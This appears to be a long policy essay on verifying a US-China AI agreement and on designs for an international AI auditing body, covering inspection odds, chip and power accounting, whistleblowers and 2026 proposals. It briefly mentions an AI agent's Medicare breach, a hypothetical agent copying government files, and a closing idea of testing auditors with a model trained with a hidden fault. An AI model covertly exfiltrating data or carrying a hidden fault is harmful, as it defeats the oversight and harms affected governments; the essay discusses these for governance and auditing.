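When AISI examines an American model, the worst likely outcome for Washington is a leak, but a Chinese inspector might come intending to cause one. An inspector checking whether a company follows a rule could also learn how it trains its models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns in its 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* that even the location of data centres and the amount of computing in them could reveal other strategic information. The problem gets worse if armies and spy agencies use the same data centres, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes they will.

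Each government also fears being the only one to keep its word. Even if both would rather slow down together than race, they may race if neither can see what the other is doing, because each thinks the worst outcome is to slow down alone. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties who would both gain from cooperating but don't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that a state that is careful alone may weaken its own industry and still suffer from the other state's accidents. Verification helps if it exposes cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

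The hardest thing to verify is that neither country is doing frontier AI work at undeclared sites. Inspectors visiting declared data centres could miss a secret one, just as nuclear inspectors missed most of Iraq's weapons programme before 1991.

### Forty declared sites and one secret one

Suppose China and the United States each declare 40 large data centres, and each may inspect five of the other's every quarter, chosen at random. The chance that inspectors visit one particular site in a given quarter is 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%. Over four quarters, with a fresh draw each time, it is:

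1 − (1 − 0.125)⁴ ≈ 41%

A government that broke the rules at one site for a whole year would therefore have a better than even chance of avoiding a visit there. Over a single quarter, its chance would be 87.5%.

If inspectors notice a violation on only half of their visits to a site, the yearly chance of catching it falls to about 23%. To have a 90% chance of visiting the site within a year, they would need to inspect 18 of the 40 sites every quarter. They could instead avoid repeat visits and cover 20 different sites a year, which raises each site's chance of a visit to 50%. But managers of a site inspected in January would then know that inspectors would not return until the following year.

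Splitting the forbidden work between two sites makes it easier to catch, because inspectors have about a 66% chance of visiting at least one of them within the year.

This arithmetic covers only the forty declared sites. Inspectors cannot draw a forty-first site that the government never declared, however many inspections the agreement allows.

Inspectors could try to find it by counting chips. If production and sales records showed that a country had acquired a million advanced chips and its declared sites held 950,000, the country would have to explain the other 50,000. This would require good records, though. American officials have been trying to stop the illegal diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and China is building its own chip industry, whose output wouldn't appear in American companies' sales records. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also notes that a developer can rent computing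 power in another country. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese use of overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A US-China agreement would have to cover overseas data centres too, and the host countries would have to consent.

### Checks on chips, buildings and people

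The 2025 proposals focus on computing power because chips are physical objects and training a frontier model takes many of them. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. This exempts small companies and universities, but it could miss someone who runs a stolen or published model on a few machines.

One paper describes six sources of evidence: features built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, and each country's own intelligence services. Ideally, each would be enough to catch a violation on its own, so a country would have to defeat all six to cheat.

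In one possible check using power meters, the developer declares what its chips did over a month, for example that they trained a certain model on certain data. Inspectors rerun random pieces of the declared work on trusted machines to see whether the results match. They then estimate the site's total computing from its electricity use. If the declared work accounts for only 80% of that total, the chips were probably doing something else as well.

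The difficulty is accounting for the chips' work precisely enough. With a 5% error at a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors could miss the work of 5,000 chips, enough to count as large-scale under Baker and colleagues' definition. Different chips can also produce slightly different results from the same calculation, so inspectors need to know how large a mismatch these differences can cause.

Harack and colleagues propose housing the trusted machines in a data centre whose hardware and software both countries have checked. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that the parties build and guard such a site jointly. As with private tests on protected hardware, inspectors would learn only whether the declaration was accurate. But a site that handled both countries' most secret models would be a very attractive target for spies, including the hosts' own.

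The two countries could also exchange teams of inspectors. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union could each keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The inspectors checked what left the plant and generally did not enter the workshops. A Chinese team in Virginia and an American team in Inner Mongolia could count the chips entering and leaving a data centre without seeing what ran on them. Each government would have a reason to treat the visiting inspectors well, because its own inspectors would be subject to the same rules. Both would have to make exceptions to their export and data laws.

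Whistleblowers could reveal a secret project that no meter had detected, and a programme to encourage them would need no new technology. But an engineer who told a foreign inspector about secret government work could go to prison in either country. For the programme to work, engineers would have to believe that their own government would honour any protection it had promised them.

| Check | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
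|---|---|---|---|
| Testing published weights | What a released model can do | In use | Misses internal models and company practices |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large buildings and power supplies | In use | Rarely shows what the chips are computing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and broken rules | Could start soon | Relies on people who may lie or be afraid to talk |
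| Private tests on protected chips | How a hidden model does on an agreed test | Partly ready | A determined state might break the protection |
| Power meters and traffic monitors | Whether declared work accounts for a site's computing | Needs research and trials | Small violations may hide in the margin of error |
| Jointly guarded data centre | Whether declarations are true, without exposing secrets | Needs design, construction and agreement | Both sides must trust the hardware |
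| Features built into new chips | What each chip ran | Years away at scale | Both sides must trust the chipmakers |

Harack and colleagues think governments could not today verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites experts who disagree widely about hardware checks between states. The most optimistic estimate is two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that such checks can't be done. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed this winter would therefore have to rely mostly on people, intelligence and tests of released models.

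### The talks in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, and China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the two governments would hold a dialogue on it (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). They held the first dialogue in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

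During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their public statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". In both, the stated purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither quoted passage mentions inspections or audits.

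The American position in November was unclear. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that there had been technical conversations but nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*). At around the same time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. This is the closest either government has come in public to discussing audits, but sharing advice on how to test a model falls far short of letting the other side test it.

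Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be very hard. Harack and colleagues rate rules for AI-enabled weapons as the least verifiable they studied, even after five years of work.

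Accounts of the summit don't make clear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month.

### Sceptics and optimists

Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, doubts that the two countries can agree on AI safety rules soon. She said in WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* that the task is technically difficult, that "trust is very low" and that neither side has much incentive to restrict itself if it doubts the other will. Trump's remarks at the Shenzhen summit, where he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, support her view.

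A related argument is that the United States should stay ahead rather than negotiate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. On that view, it matters a great deal whether the US lead is eight months, as CAISI estimates, or four to seven, as AISI does. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. If no lead ever feels safe, a more accurate estimate won't make anyone more willing to slow down.

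Most optimists don't claim that the two countries trust each other. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* makes the same case for verification as a way to let both countries slow AI development. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, defended official talks before the May summit, arguing that a model can do catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising".

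The sceptics have the stronger case on inspecting secret models, at least for the next few years, because the tools aren't ready and neither government has publicly asked for them. The optimists' case is stronger for measures that reveal almost nothing, such as a warning channel. But a warning channel works only if a government knows what its companies' agents have done, and OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

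The two countries could also test a published model together. CAISI and a Chinese institute could run the same tests on DeepSeek V4 and then exchange code and logs, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with Llama in 2024. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, and the two institutes might find out why CAISI and DeepSeek got such different results.

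## Should an international body do the auditing?

Most of the international AI bodies that politicians and company heads proposed in 2026 would not send inspectors into a laboratory. The proposals draw on four designs, which differ widely in what the United States and China would have to concede.

### Four designs

An inspectorate would send its own staff into AI companies, as the IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an agency that would monitor compliance with international standards and might eventually run tests inside data centres. The paper recommends pilot projects first, to learn how to do this without spreading secrets. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency with broader powers, which would receive reports of computing use directly from the hardware and agree limits on computing with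 its members. The members would put restrictions on selling advanced chips to non-members.

A certifier would examine countries' AI regulators and leave the companies to them, much as ICAO does in aviation.

A standards body would write common rules for testing and collect incident reports, but it would have no inspectors. The Network already works on testing methods, so governments could build on that work.

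A US-led industry body, funded by AI companies and supervised by the US government, would test models. Other countries could take part, but largely on terms set by the US government.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) ranks forms of monitoring by how intrusive they are, from countries reporting on themselves, through checks on national regulators, to inspections of large data centres. Inspections would produce the best evidence about a company, but its home state would have to concede the most to allow them.

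### How certifying countries would work

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, set out a detailed plan for a certifier, which they call the International AI Organization (IAIO). It would leave out systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. In outline, it would work like this:

1. A group of countries founds the IAIO, which writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
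2. Each country puts the standards into its own law. For example, it might require licences for models that take more than 10^24 computing operations to train, for companies that train on a large scale, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The country's regulator examines its companies. A country without enough experts can ask the IAIO to do the technical work, but it imposes any penalties itself.
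4. The IAIO audits the country's laws and checks whether the regulator enforces them. If the country passes, the IAIO certifies it.
5. Certified countries refuse to import goods if anyone in the supply chain used AI from an uncertified country. They can also stop selling that country advanced chips.

American officials would therefore inspect American companies, and the international auditors would inspect the officials' work. Foreigners would rarely have a reason to see a model's weights.

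The trade bans are meant to enforce the certification. Normally, governments have to agree to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and each would prefer the others to bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making the bans a condition of certification, so that every certified country already has them in its law. Trade with a country that broke the agreement would then stop unless governments agreed to change the rules. But if one large market left the scheme, others might follow.

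Suppose country A loses its certificate because its regulator grants licences without testing anything. A's AI company can then no longer sell in country B. Carmakers that used the company's model to design their brakes can't sell there either, whether they are in A or in certified country C. A's government would therefore hear complaints from far more businesses than the AI company alone.

This threat was easier to imagine in 2023 than it is now. If the United States were the uncertified country, B would have to turn away goods from any manufacturer that had used ChatGPT or Claude in its design work, and customs officers could not easily tell which ones had. Doing so would probably hurt B more than OpenAI. The ban on chips has a similar weakness, because American companies design the most advanced chips and Washington already restricts sales to China. The penalties would therefore work best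 on a middle-sized country that tried to attract AI companies with lax rules, and worst on the two countries where most frontier developers are based.

A narrower ban, covering only AI services and products with a built-in model, would be easier to enforce and to defend at the World Trade Organization. Under the WTO's "necessity test", a measure can fail if a less restrictive one was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think trade controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass if they reduced the risk.

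Trager and colleagues also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which audits countries' defences against money laundering and publicly lists the countries whose defences are weak. In 2012, 36% of countries complied with its recommendations, and by 2022 the figure was 76%. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much money laundering this prevented. The effect of an AI certifier could be similarly hard to measure.

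The plan also assumed that the leading AI countries would soon have regulators to certify. The United States still has no national licensing of frontier models, so it would fail certification under the rules that Trager and colleagues sketch.

### Altman's forum and Hassabis's standards body

At a summit in India earlier in 2026, Sam Altman said the world may need "something like an IAEA" that could respond quickly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By June he was instead proposing a forum potentially led by the United States, which Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports he and other executives discussed over lunch with heads of state.

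Altman set out the idea in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as saying that the forum would set standards, analyse models' capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". A country that broke the rules could presumably lose access. The US government showed in June that it could cut off access by itself, even for allies, so members would have to trust it not to do so for its own reasons.

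Two weeks later Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposes a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, with funding from the industry and supervision by the SEC. The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* gives the main terms. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models from any country would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

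The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Dario Amodei instead wanted a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models. Hassabis told Axios he hoped the new body would be working by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The accord the White House announced in September differed from the plan by letting each company choose its own auditor.

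The plan gives foreign developers little reason to take part beyond access to American customers, as ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out. Even the threat of losing that access is weak for a Chinese company that publishes its weights, because Americans could download the model from elsewhere.

### The Call for Control and the Manchester Compact

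On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the appeal that Australia backed after the Medicare breach. The text, published on the Finnish president's website, has 22 initial signatories from twenty countries and the European Commission. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

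The Call mainly proposes a standards body, although the word "verification" leaves room for inspectors later. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, though others could still sign. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the Call. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, was more impatient, writing in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) that the urgency of the situation requires practical solutions.

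Two days after the launch, the heads of major AI companies asked the UN to regulate their technology. Amodei told the meeting that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). A company that says this to the UN will find it harder to object in principle to an international auditor's request for access, but it can still object to the terms.

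Britain made its own proposal on 30 November, a "Manchester Compact" that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists four aims: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and AI benefits the public. AISI is to publish proposed standards before this month's G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

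The G20 has no permanent staff, let alone inspectors, so any right to enter a company would have to come from national law or from the company itself. The compact could still give an auditor who was already inside a standard that the company had not written.

| Proposal | Whom or what it would audit | Auditor | Right of entry | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The IAIO (2023) | National regulators | The IAIO | With the country's consent | Trade bans |
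| Altman's forum (July) | Models, by analysing their abilities and risks | A US-led group that includes independent experts | Unspecified | Loss of access to the technology |
| Hassabis's standards body (July) | Frontier models from any country | The body, with US agencies | Voluntary at first, then a condition of release in the US | Exclusion from the US market |
| Call for Control (September) | Developers | "Qualified evaluators" | "Sufficient access", still undefined | None |
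| Manchester Compact (November) | Developers | Independent experts | Unspecified | None so far |

Only Hassabis's body and the IAIO combine an audit with a penalty for failing it. Both penalties depend on access to markets, and national governments would have to impose them.

### Trump's objection

President Trump has rejected worldwide regulation. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A more serious argument for a similar position is that American voters can remove a president who regulates AI badly but not an international official. An international rule might also slow American companies, which publish a good deal about their safety work, more than Chinese companies that break the rule in secret.

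A certifier would partly answer this objection, because elected governments would remain in charge of their own companies. It would also give Washington the outside assessment it lacks of how China supervises its developers. But China would insist on the same assessment of the United States, and the IAIO could not see secret military projects in either country.

Trump's objection applies least to a US-led body. Hassabis told Axios in July that what he was hearing from the administration was "very positive". A US-led body may be the only one of the four designs Trump would accept, but it is also the one China is least likely to join.

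### Could governments agree in time?

IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the dates of the Manchester summit as 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after Burnham announced his plan. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham conceded the world could not wait for the summit.

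Governments can set up an international body quickly when they want to. In 1944, 52 of them negotiated the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization in about a month, as Trager and colleagues recount. Countries can also found a body without a treaty, as they did for the organisation that monitors elections in Europe. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting with a few major players and letting the trade rules draw in the rest.

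Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of a regime within six months of a global summit, but there have been several summits since 2023 and no such regime exists. They accept that talks take much longer when countries' interests diverge, as American and Chinese interests do here. A few willing countries could probably set up a system for sharing incident reports within months, but an inspectorate with access to American and Chinese laboratories would take years and might never be set up.

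Even a quick agreement might settle on the wrong standards. In a letter that Burnham cited, AISI wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. If a treaty fixed today's techniques in law, companies could be certified for using techniques that no longer work. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at first, which would be much easier for a technical body than for a conference of governments.

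### Who would control the body?

Strong states might gain control of an international auditor, or weak ones might use it to learn the strong states' secrets. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, because the leading countries may refuse to join if they have no more say than anyone else. But if the United States and China both had great influence on the board, it might never publish a harsh report on either.

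China has called for a global organisation open to all countries rather than one under American leadership, according to ITPro. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) describes an ambition to build an alternative set of institutions. The likely danger is two rival bodies, each approving its own side's models. A ministry in Kenya or Indonesia would then have little reason to trust either body's certificate.

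Companies could capture the body too. Hassabis proposes a board with a majority of independent members, but the industry would pay most of the bills, and the body would test his own company's models. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, has a better safeguard. It divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal votes, so businesses cannot outvote the other members. An AI body could give one chamber to developers, another to their home states and a third to countries without a frontier developer. The first two could still outvote the third unless important decisions needed its consent.

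### Leaks through the rulebook

Trager and colleagues rely on home regulators to keep most secrets away from the IAIO, but some could leak through the standards. Suppose the IAIO requires a licence for training runs above 10^24 operations, and an American company discovers a method that is ten times as efficient. It could then build an equally dangerous model with 10^23 operations, without a licence. The IAIO would have to lower its threshold, and every rival would learn from the change that a much better method exists.

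A regulator can know how efficient a method is without knowing how it works, so the leak would be limited. The United States could also recommend a new threshold without explaining it, but other countries might then suspect it of trying to burden their companies.

For more sensitive evidence, Trager and colleagues recommend copying how the IAEA handles intelligence from its members. Only a few staff see the material, under non-disclosure agreements, and a country can brief the director general in private. They expect such measures to reduce the risk of leaks but not eliminate it. The risk would be greater for an inspectorate, because its staff would see training methods directly and later return home to many countries.

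### Is European law enough?

Europeans could reasonably ask why they need another institution. The AI Act already lets the Commission demand access to a model and fine its developer, and nobody has yet seen how well these powers work. Years of talks about a global body could also give companies an excuse to delay complying with existing law.

This is a good argument against waiting for a treaty, but a weaker one against having an international body at all, because the AI Act protects Europeans. Kenya, whose president signed the Call for Control, cannot use the Commission's powers or read its confidential files. The Act also may not cover experimental models that never reach the European market. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the Call too, so she evidently sees room for an international body alongside the Act.

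### What it could do without the home states

An international body could not inspect an American or Chinese laboratory if the laboratory's own government refused it access. If the developer's country did not join, the body could test only models with published weights and, with the developer's permission, closed models through an API.

An international body might achieve most by collecting incident reports from the victims. Suppose Kenya, Canada and Denmark each notice an unknown program copying files from a government website. Each incident would seem minor on its own, but if all three countries send the times, network addresses and methods to one office, its staff may see that the same agent was responsible and ask the likely developer to explain. The developer could refuse, but the three governments would already have evidence.

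The threshold idea in the Call for Control is harder to carry out. Governments might agree to meet whenever a model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in more than half of its attempts. The international body could run that test on the next Kimi model as soon as the weights were public. But it would learn that an internal OpenAI prototype had passed the threshold only if OpenAI or the US government chose to tell it, possibly months later.

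Market states could let the body use some of their legal powers. The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, so it could try to appoint the body's staff if they met its conditions. Canada and Australia could pass laws accepting the same evaluation. A developer would then face a single demand for access from several markets. The members would have to decide in advance whether to restrict a model if its home state blocked the examination.

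### Who would audit the auditors?

In the timber industry, more than forty organisations certify forests and wood products for the Forest Stewardship Council, and a separate company, Assurance Services International, audits all of them. Electrical testing bodies review one another instead. In aviation, the United States accepts ICAO's audits but also runs its own checks on foreign regulators, so ICAO's mistakes do not automatically carry over into American decisions.

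Members of an international AI auditing body could combine several checks on its work. Teams from several countries could review the body every few years, with no reviewer from a country whose companies or regulators it had just examined. Each member could keep the right to run its own tests. A separate firm could check how the body stores secrets and who has had access to them.

None of this would show whether the inspectors were good at finding dangerous models. Members could test that with a practical exam, as the OPCW does with the laboratories that analyse its samples. One country's institute would train a model with a hidden fault and mix it with several sound models. The inspectors would have to say which model was faulty and how. If they found the fault in only three exams out of ten, the countries relying on their reports ought to know that a clean one is weak evidence that a model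 is sound.
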